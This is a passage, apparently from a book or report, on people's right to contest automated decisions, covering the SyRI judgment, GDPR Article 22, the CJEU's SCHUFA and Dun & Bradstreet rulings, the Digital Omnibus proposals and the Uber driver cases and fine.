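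Hardly anyone could have challenged SyRI individually, because people can't dispute a risk report they don't know about. In 2018 a group of civil rights organisations, joined by two well-known writers and later by the trade union federation FNV, challenged the legislation itself. They did not have to show that the system had made a mistake about anyone in particular.

The District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. It accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, and even has a responsibility to do so. But it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. Without information about the indicators and the model, the court could not check the government's claims, and people could not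 defend themselves against a risk report. Dutch courts may not test acts of parliament against the constitution but can test them against treaties, so the judges could set aside legislation that parliament had approved. The government did not appeal.

The organisations won against a whole system in about two years, while parents spent much longer losing one case after another. This was partly because the two groups had to prove different things. A mother with an incomplete set of receipts had to argue that she deserved an exception. The organisations could make the state justify the system, and the state's secrecy, which would have defeated an individual, became the best argument against it.

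Individual challenges can also be political. The Council of State changed the all-or-nothing rule for everyone when it decided appeals brought by individual parents. The earlier appeals had some effect too. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the Eindhoven families, noticed the pattern because she handled their cases one after another, and journalists and a few members of parliament used those cases to turn the matter into a public scandal. Australia's Robodebt scheme of automated welfare debts also ended after individual claimants went to court.

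Collective challenges also depend on organisations with money, lawyers and an interest in the subject, and these organisations choose which systems to contest. A parent who needs a €10,000 debt cancelled this month can't wait for one of them to contest the system that produced it. Even a complete victory doesn't help her unless someone reopens her file. In the Netherlands, that took a compensation scheme, which has kept many families waiting for years.

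On Pettit's account, an appeal is political because it subjects public power to a citizen's control, whether one person brings it or a thousand. An appeal that can only correct a receipt gives her control over how the state applies its rule to her. To have control over the rule itself, she needs a forum that can reject it, and usually other people to bring the case with her. The SyRI judgment did not settle the matter permanently. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on sharing and analysing data across public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

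## The right to contest in EU data protection law

The organisations that defeated SyRI relied on a human rights treaty, but an individual turned down by a lender or an employer's software is more likely to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 is the only article of the GDPR that gives people a right to contest a decision. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, its second makes three exceptions, and its third requires safeguards, including the right to contest, under two of those exceptions. A person therefore has the right to contest only if Article 22 restricts the decision and one of those two exceptions permits it.

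### The decisions that Article 22 covers

For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

A legal effect changes what someone is entitled to, such as when an agency stops a benefit. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the articles but aren't binding by themselves, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects. In their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the national data protection authorities add decisions about health services and university admission. They think targeted advertising usually doesn't have such an effect, but could if a company keeps showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people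 in financial trouble.

The word "solely" excludes far more decisions than the requirement of a significant effect. If a loan officer reads the applicant's file, considers the score alongside everything else and refuses her, Article 22 doesn't apply. To prevent abuse of this limit, a token gesture by an employee doesn't count as human involvement under the guidelines. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The manager who turned down Mikhail Arroyo without knowing what his supposed record was about would fail that test. Dutch judges have applied a similar test to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts.

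Even so, Article 22 does not help a person when a competent employee with real influence on her case handles it badly. When the Michigan agency reviewed fraud findings in which staff had taken some part, it reversed nearly half of them. If those employees had real influence, a European in the same position would need to find a right of appeal in another law.

### Three exceptions and their safeguards

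An organisation needs one of three grounds to make a solely automated decision with significant effects, and the source of the right to contest depends on which ground applies.

| Ground for the decision | Example | Source of the right to contest |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for a contract with the person | sifting tens of thousands of job applications | Article 22(3) |
| EU or national law authorises it | an automated tax assessment | the law that authorises it |
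| The person has explicitly consented | an instant online loan, with a loan officer as the alternative | Article 22(3) |

The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. An automated decision isn't necessary for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by effective means that intrude less on people's privacy. The guidelines give the job applications in the table as an example that may meet this test. Consent must be free as well as explicit. It is doubtful that consent is free when a loan applicant's only alternative to the software is no loan, and even more doubtful when a worker gives it to an employer.

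When the legal ground for an automated decision is contract or consent, the decision-maker must at least provide human intervention, let the person express her point of view, and let her contest the decision. The invented applicant's lender has recorded her income as 2,100 instead of 2,700. If she had only the right to human intervention, an employee could glance at her score of 570 and confirm it. The right to express her view lets her send a payslip, and the right to contest should mean that somebody has to treat the payslip as a reason to change the result.

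The GDPR leaves most of the procedure open. It sets no standard for overturning a decision and doesn't suspend the refusal while the applicant contests it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. The GDPR gives the lender one month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, or up to three months if the matter is complex. If the lender ignores her, she can go to court or complain to the data protection authority free of charge. The authority can fine the lender up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

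People who only want to correct a mistake in their data have an easier route, which doesn't depend on how much a human was involved. Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of the data about her, and Article 16 entitles her to have the income figure corrected. But a corrected file doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider last month's refusal. The version of her who missed a payment while in hospital has an accurate file, and Article 16 lets her add a supplementary statement only if the file is incomplete for the lender's purposes. Nothing in that article tells the lender how much weight to give the statement. (Her hospital stay is also health data, which a solely automated decision may use only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.)

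Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions that a statute authorises. The statute must contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, but Article 22 doesn't list them, and national legislatures have made different choices. German law lets health insurers refuse some claims automatically under binding fee scales if they offer Article 22(3)'s three safeguards and tell people about them. French law allows fully automated administrative decisions but requires a human to decide the administrative appeal. The Dutch GDPR implementation act names the three safeguards for private organisations and is less specific about public bodies.

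This is a weak point, because the decisions that ruined people in Michigan and the Netherlands were of the kind that public bodies make under statutes. A legislature that writes a harsh rule can also write the procedure for challenging it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since indicated that such a statute should offer at least the same three safeguards, which gives judges a reason to reject one that offers none. But the person affected must first find out what the statute provides and, if it falls short, challenge the statute as well as the decision.

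### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about what the "right not to be subject" to a decision means. It could be a prohibition, which would bar anyone from making such a decision unless an exception applies, or a right that people have to invoke, which would let an organisation go ahead until somebody objects. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, set out both readings and found the text ambiguous.

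The text favours the second reading, since Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. Tosoni (2021) defends this view in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions*. This reading also has a practical advantage, because a prohibition would cover even decisions that people welcome. Automatic approval of a loan, for example, is a solely automated decision with legal effects, so under a prohibition the bank would need one of the three grounds even though no customer would object.

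The structure of the article favours reading it as a prohibition, as the data protection authorities do and as Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) do in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*. If it were instead a right that people had to invoke, a lender with no legal ground for deciding by software alone would act lawfully towards everyone who did not invoke it, and would owe them none of the three safeguards. A lender that had such a ground would owe the safeguards to all its applicants. It would be strange for the law to demand less from the lender with the weaker justification.

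The dispute matters most to people who never learn of the decision. Suppose an employer uses software to discard 900 of 1,000 job applications without a valid ground for doing so, and 20 of the rejected applicants suspect this and object. If the right has to be invoked, the employer must answer for at most 20 decisions. If Article 22 is a prohibition, all 900 decisions are unlawful, and the data protection authority can act even if no applicant complains.

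But a prohibition gives the 900 applicants little protection if the employer has a valid ground, because the decisions are then lawful. Each applicant has a right to contest her decision, but she won't use it unless she knows about it. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people that automated decision-making of this kind exists, which they generally do in a privacy notice. It doesn't explicitly require them to tell a particular person that software has just decided her case. Someone who hears nothing after applying for a job can't tell whether software or an employee rejected her application, or whether the company is still deciding.

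### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice settled the dispute on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a negative score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete an entry that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to say which data it had used and how it had weighted them, calling this a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no further action, and OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

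On SCHUFA's view, neither company would have owed OQ a useful explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed not to have decided anything, and the lender, which had made the decision, generally couldn't explain the score. If an employee at the lender had signed the refusal, the lender could also have argued that its decision wasn't solely automated, and Article 22 would have covered neither company.

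The Court closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software had produced that probability without human involvement. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself affected people significantly. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also described Article 22(1) as a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

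A credit agency in this position needs one of the three grounds for its scores. Germany has a statute on scoring, and the Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether the statute meets Article 22's requirements for authorising such decisions. It isn't clear that it does, because it regulates the use of scores but gives people no right to contest them.

The judgment helps people considerably, because they can now take their challenge to the company that knows how it made the score. But whether a score is a decision depends on what somebody else does with it. Suppose one bank rejects everyone with a score below 600, while loan officers at another often overrule the score. A score of 570 is then a decision if the agency sends it to the first bank, but probably isn't if it goes to the second. The Court accepted that relying on the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but it set no minimum.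 Lenders and agencies therefore have an incentive to say that the score is only one factor, which an applicant will find hard to disprove.

A challenge to the agency can also change only part of the decision. If the agency accepts the applicant's payslip, it can raise her score from 570 to 630. It can't lower the bank's threshold or grant the loan, so she still has to ask the bank to reconsider.

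### How much information people can demand

People need to know something about a score to contest it, and scholars have argued since the GDPR's adoption about how much they can demand to know. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave the most sceptical answer. They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. They argue that once the applicant has been refused, the GDPR doesn't entitle her to an explanation of that decision.

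Wachter and colleagues rely mainly on where the regulation mentions an explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, which isn't binding, but not in Article 22(3). The European Parliament had proposed including an explanation among the safeguards in the article itself, so the omission looks deliberate. The binding articles instead require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and about their envisaged consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this information when an organisation collects or obtains data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15, the right of access, uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that it too concerns how the system works in general. They call the result a limited "right to be informed". They regard this limitation as a flaw in the law and suggest ways to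 repair it.

Selbst and Powles (2017) reply in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she must at least be able to use it to exercise her rights. A general description of credit scoring would fail this test for someone who wants to know whether her own score is wrong.

*The Right to Contest Automated Decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2021) treats the right to contest as a guarantee of due process and the key provision for working out how much transparency the GDPR requires. On this account, if the law gives people a right to contest a decision, it must also give them what they need to do so. Transparency serves that purpose, so the absence of the word "explanation" from Article 22(3) matters less than Wachter and colleagues suppose.

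This changes what an organisation has to disclose. In an earlier article, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018), Bayamlıoğlu lists four things:

- the data that went into the decision;
- the norms in the system, meaning what it infers from the data and the rule by which it turns the inference into a decision;
- the context of the decision and its further consequences;
- the people and organisations who are accountable for it.

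For the invented applicant, the first item is the income of 2,100 and the missed payment. The second is the formula and the threshold of 600. The third might include the fact that other lenders will see the refusal, and from the fourth she would learn whether to write to the lender or to a credit agency. With all four she could challenge the data, the way the lender applied its rule, or the rule itself.

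Many machine learning models contain no rule as readable as "minus 40 for each missed payment". Bayamlıoğlu argues that people can still contest the norms a system follows in its behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. If a model in practice marks down everyone who has moved house twice in a year, the lender should have to defend that as a rule. This seems right as an account of what contesting requires, but somebody has to discover the pattern first, and an applicant who sees only her own result cannot.

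As an interpretation of the GDPR, the argument leaves a gap. The right to contest in Article 22(3) applies only to solely automated decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. If transparency follows from that right, it does not extend to decisions authorised by statute, and people subject to those decisions depend on the statute for protection.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed the meaning of "meaningful information" in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the agency resisted, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

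In 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that ruling, the city refused because it thought the agency had disclosed enough. CK appealed, and Vienna's administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation doesn't qualify, because most people couldn't use either. Telling the person how far different data about her would have changed the result may be enough.

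The Court derived all this from the purpose of the right of access, which includes enabling people to state their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). Its reasoning is close to Bayamlıoğlu's and hard to reconcile with the view that Article 15 covers only how a system works in general. Wachter and colleagues were right that the binding text does not explicitly state a right to an explanation, but the Court interpreted the text as containing one.

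The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. In Houston, by contrast, SAS kept its code secret even from the school district that used its scores.

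The judgment still helps people contest decisions less than it seems to. The kind of explanation the Court said may be enough resembles a counterfactual, which reveals a mistake in a person's file only if it happens to concern the faulty entry. The hypothetical applicant's right to a copy of her data partly makes up for this, because the copy would show the wrong income figure. That right does not help her in harder cases, where the data are correct but she suspects that the lender misapplied its rule or that the rule treats people like her unfairly. She would then need a way to test the explanation or compare her result with other people's.

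She also has to take the explanation on trust, because a short account in plain language can be wrong or leave out the factor that mattered, and she can't tell by reading it. The authority or court that examines the protected information could tell, but it may decide that she must not see that information. She then depends on its diligence, which is still much better than depending on the agency's.

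The explanation comes only on request, and Article 15 doesn't provide for a new decision if the explanation is poor. More than five years after winning in the federal court, CK was still litigating over the agency's disclosure duties in a dispute about a €10 phone contract. Few people would litigate for that long, and a person who needs a flat or a job this month can't wait that long. Other people still benefit from the case, because agencies now know what they have to disclose and can no longer refuse by citing trade secrets in general terms.

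### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 and giving organisations more grounds for refusing access requests. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission presents as simplification. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 but did not carry out a full impact assessment.

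Article 22 opens with a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Commission wanted to replace this with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only on one of the three grounds. The new wording is clearer in one respect, because legislatures usually use "may only" to word a prohibition. But the Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it equally well.

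The three safeguards, including the right to contest, would have stayed. Arguably, more people would have acquired them. If a lender replaces its loan officers with software under the looser exception, its applicants gain a right to contest that the GDPR never gave them against the officers. But they would lose an argument against having the decision automated at all. At present, a person can object that the lender didn't need to leave the decision to software because its staff could have made it. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would no longer be enough.

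The change on access requests was to Article 12, which already lets organisations refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to let them also refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and to let them refuse if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. This would have undercut the Court of Justice's judgment of October 2023 in case C-307/22, about a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist. The Court held that he didn't have to give a reason and that the first copy was free. People who contest a decision usually want their data for a similar purpose, to find out whether they have a case.

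The proposal responds to a real problem. Some people send access requests hoping the company will make a mistake and pay them to go away, and small firms have few ways to deal with them. But a company can't easily distinguish these people from a worker who wants evidence, and it has a strong incentive to treat the worker as one of them.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec examined, for the European Trade Union Institute, how four workplace cases in which workers or regulators had succeeded would have gone under the Commission's proposal. The cases included claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that employers would have more grounds for resisting access requests, and that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a human could have made the decisions.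 This is a legal thought experiment by researchers on the workers' side, and judges might have reached the same results on other grounds. Still, the drivers needed the companies' records to make their case, and the proposal would have made those records easier to withhold.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. They opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition matters to anyone who wants to contest a decision because the rights in the GDPR apply only to personal data. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, draws on the opinion to demand that companies have clear evidence of abuse before refusing an access request, and that people never have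 to justify making one.

Governments at first moved partway towards the critics' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* examines a compromise text from early 2026 in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The drafters had deleted the change to Article 22 and the new definition of personal data. They had kept the new ground for refusing access requests but tightened it, so that a company would have to demonstrate an abusive intention rather than just reasonable grounds to believe in one. EDRi welcomed the deletions but still wanted the Council to reject the change on access, because it would write a concept of abuse into the rules for all the rights in Articles 15 to 22.

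The change to Article 22 seems to have returned after being deleted. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, contains a recital that keeps the language of a right not to be subject to a decision but restores the Commission's view of contracts. On that view, an organisation may use software alone to make a decision even if a human could also make it, and should choose the least intrusive automated method if several work equally well. The test in the authorities' guidelines is whether less intrusive means of any kind would work, whereas under the recital an organisation would compare only automated methods with each other.

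For access requests, the June draft also requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include people who send many near-identical requests in order to do harm, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Another example, requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", is more worrying for anyone with a dispute. A worker who asks for her data during a dismissal case certainly hopes to affect the procedure. She and her employer will disagree about whether she hopes to affect it "adversely", and she may have to go to court over the request before she can contest the dismissal there.

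The Council agreed its final mandate four months later, on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany's objections included the missing impact assessment. The mandate keeps the wording of the definition of personal data, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that part of the Commission's idea returns in a new article on pseudonymised data, which have had names and other direct identifiers removed. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The mandate would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though Cornelißen notes that the Council's press release leaves open how much easier.

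None of this is law yet. The Council, the Commission and the European Parliament can start negotiating a final text only when Parliament has its own position, which it planned to adopt in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the two members leading Parliament's work disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) calls for real deregulation. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, has since reported that Parliament's negotiations paused after a split inside the EPP. The February date therefore looks optimistic. In the meantime, Article 22 remains in force in its original wording,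 as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

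## Human involvement in the Uber driver cases

Article 22 does not apply when a human has real influence on a decision, so a company accused of breaking it has good reason to point to an employee who took part. Uber did so when four drivers sued it in Amsterdam. Each had received a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, only one of the messages described the behaviour that had led to the deactivation, so the other three drivers had nothing specific to deny. Uber told all four that its decision was final, and they lost their income from the app.

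The accusations began with software that applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. A team in Kraków examined the flagged cases, and Uber said that it deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. Under its protocols, they had to consider facts beyond the software's report. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not meaningful for three of the four drivers.

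### What a reviewer has to do

Uber lost on appeal because it couldn't show that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*, Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had or how they had influenced the decisions. Turki reports that Uber also hadn't shown that they had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which Uber's team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

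Under the ruling, the company must be able to prove that a human was really involved, meaning that the person looked at more than the software's output, knew enough to notice a mistake and could reject what the software proposed. This requirement matters because a driver in London has no way to find out what two employees in Kraków did with his file.

Figures on how often reviewers disagree with the software would help, but a low rate can have two explanations. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and the reviewers clear two of them. Either the software is almost always right or the reviewers hardly look at the cases. A careful second investigation of a random sample would show which. If it suggested that about 100 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the reviewers would have caught at most 2 per cent of the mistakes, and their agreement with the software would be very weak evidence that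 a flag was right.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The driver didn't dispute this, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview can matter. For example, the software might treat a long route as a detour meant to raise the fare when the police had closed the road. An employee who looks only at the recorded route has the same information as the software, but the driver can explain that the road was closed.

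BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to state their view before the company decides. That probably goes too far as a general definition of human involvement. An employee who checked the road closures could clear the driver without speaking to him, and the court seems to have treated the lack of contact as evidence against Uber alongside the other gaps in its account. An interview doesn't prove human involvement either, since an employee can listen to the driver and then confirm the software's decision regardless. A better test would be whether anything the driver said could have changed the result.

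Uber still maintains that its review was meaningful. After the ruling, a spokesperson said the case concerned only a few drivers, whom the company had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. That is a good reason not to apply the findings to everything Uber does, particularly since the court based its decision on what Uber failed to prove.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

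The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, six drivers wanted their data from Uber and information on how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their ratings. In the other, three drivers wanted similar information from Ola, an Indian competitor, including the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile it kept on each of them. The drivers largely won both cases. A Dutch court had already ordered Ola in 2021 to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a court in the Netherlands recognised a right to such an explanation.

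The Court of Appeal required the companies to disclose which factors their systems took into account and how much weight each had at an aggregate level. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) argues that this amounts to a real explanation, because the information has to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies had objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and Uber argued that it would also help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that they could disclose part of the information without revealing those secrets, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate.

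The drivers had a right to some of their data in a machine-readable form, and the court held that a PDF doesn't qualify, according to WageIndicator. To check whether his pay per kilometre has fallen over a thousand rides, a driver needs figures he can load into a spreadsheet.

The rulings have an awkward limit, however. The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš thinks that the text also allows a broader reading, and points out that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated. The narrow reading means that a company can escape two duties at once by involving an employee. It no longer has to let the person contest the decision under Article 22, and it no longer has to explain what the software contributed. The fourth driver got a conversation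 with Uber but neither of these rights. Someone whom a careless employee has interviewed may therefore have weaker rights than someone whom nobody has heard. (The EU's Platform Work Directive partly closes this gap for platform workers, because it also covers decisions that software merely supports.)

The drivers won their case but did not get their explanation promptly. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order for two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with* that Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the automated part of the decision. The penalty had reached €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and was still growing.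 Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database, gives the same figures. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

### The Dutch authority's fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the case because Uber has headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest so far under the GDPR.

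The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they flagged for possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority found that the systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

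Uber disputes the central finding. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also says its current policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions.

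The figure of 126 gives Uber's objection some force. If that year was typical of all five, about 630 drivers lost their accounts over ratings, and the fine comes to roughly €1.3 million per driver. But this count leaves out the drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud and those it suspended over ratings but did not permanently deactivate. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so it was not meant to match the drivers' losses.

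The Dutch court and the Dutch authority dealt with different kinds of involvement, which are easy to confuse because both cases concerned blocked drivers.

| Decision | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deactivation of three drivers for fraud | Two employees reviewed each case | Court: Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic |
| Permanent deactivation of a fourth driver for fraud | Uber also interviewed the driver | Court: real human intervention was plausible |
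| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Usually brief, with human review before any permanent deactivation | Authority: solely automated |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never automated | Authority: solely automated in some cases |

Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Records should be able to settle the dispute about low ratings. If employees decided these cases, Uber ought to be able to show who they were, what they looked at and how often they kept a driver whom the system had marked for removal. The temporary suspensions raise a harder legal question, because Uber's main defence is that they were short.

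### Whether a few days without work is a significant effect

Article 22 covers a suspension only if it has a legal effect on the driver or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CNIL reasoned that a driver whose account Uber has blocked can't accept rides or earn money through the app, so the decision affects them significantly. This is clearly right for a permanent deactivation, but whether a block of two or three days has a significant effect depends on how much the driver relies on the app.

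Suppose a driver earns €130 a day after fuel and works six days a week, for a total of €780. His car lease and insurance cost €300 a week, which leaves him €480 to live on. If Uber blocks him for three of his six working days, he earns €390 and has €90 left after the lease and insurance, so losing half his working days cuts the money he lives on by 81 per cent. For a driver who has a full-time job and drives on Friday evenings in a car she already owns, the same block costs at most one evening's earnings. A third driver, who uses two apps, can spend the three days working through the other one, perhaps with longer waits between rides.

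Uber could identify significant suspensions without investigating every driver's household budget, which a company could reasonably say it can't do. It knows how many hours each person drives through its app, even if it doesn't know what they earn elsewhere, and it could treat any suspension of someone who drives full time as significant. This would sometimes protect a driver who had other income, but that seems a minor drawback.

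The length of a block is also an imperfect guide to the harm it does, because a driver usually learns it only afterwards. On the first morning, he can't tell whether Uber will restore his account the next day or never. If he has to decide that day whether to pay the lease or look for other work, a three-day suspension can do some of the damage of a permanent one. Uber could remove much of this uncertainty, even before anyone looks at the evidence, by telling him when someone will review the case and keeping to that date.

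The authorities' guidelines partly support both sides. They list prolonged or permanent effects as a sign that a decision is significant, which favours Uber, but they also treat a significant effect on someone's circumstances as sufficient. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broad view in the parallel case about pay. The price of one ride hardly affects a driver's income, but the court considered Uber's pricing system "taken as a whole", as a series of decisions that together determine what a driver can earn. If a few cents per ride can add up to a significant effect, it is hard to see why losing half a week's rides could never be one. A one-hour block on a quiet afternoon is harder to call significant, unless it happens repeatedly.

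A stronger objection to counting short suspensions is that platforms have to act quickly, because a driver who is cheating passengers can cheat more of them while an employee studies the file. But Article 22 allows an automatic block if it is necessary for the contract and the driver can have a person reconsider it, so a company could suspend the account at once and hear the driver the same day. The company would still have to show that no less intrusive method, such as holding back the disputed fare while the driver kept working, would be effective. Holding back the fare would probably be enough for one suspicious detour, though not for an accusation of assault.

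The Dutch authority seems less willing to accept review after the event. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. That rule is sensible for permanent deactivation, since nothing is urgent once the account has been suspended. But for the first few hours of a suspension, a prompt hearing afterwards may protect the driver just as well and protect passengers better.

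### Complaints that organisations bring

A French driver acting alone could not easily have shown that Uber's suspensions were automatic, because one blocked account might be an employee's mistake. Similar complaints from 171 drivers give a regulator reason to ask how the system works. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme collected these complaints, and Sterling reports that the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions. In the Amsterdam cases, the union ADCU and the organisation Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers.

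Article 80 of the GDPR allows people to have a non-profit organisation complain or sue on their behalf. Member states can choose whether organisations may also act without instructions from anyone affected. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report by Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, recommends making all of Article 80 mandatory in every member state. This would most help workers who don't know that software has made a decision about them or who are afraid to put their name on a complaint.

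The French complaint also led to two earlier fines, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. With the 2026 fine, the total is about €1.125 billion, although Uber is contesting the 2024 and 2026 fines. The authority took six years to rule on the automated decisions, and the fines don't compensate drivers for lost work. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

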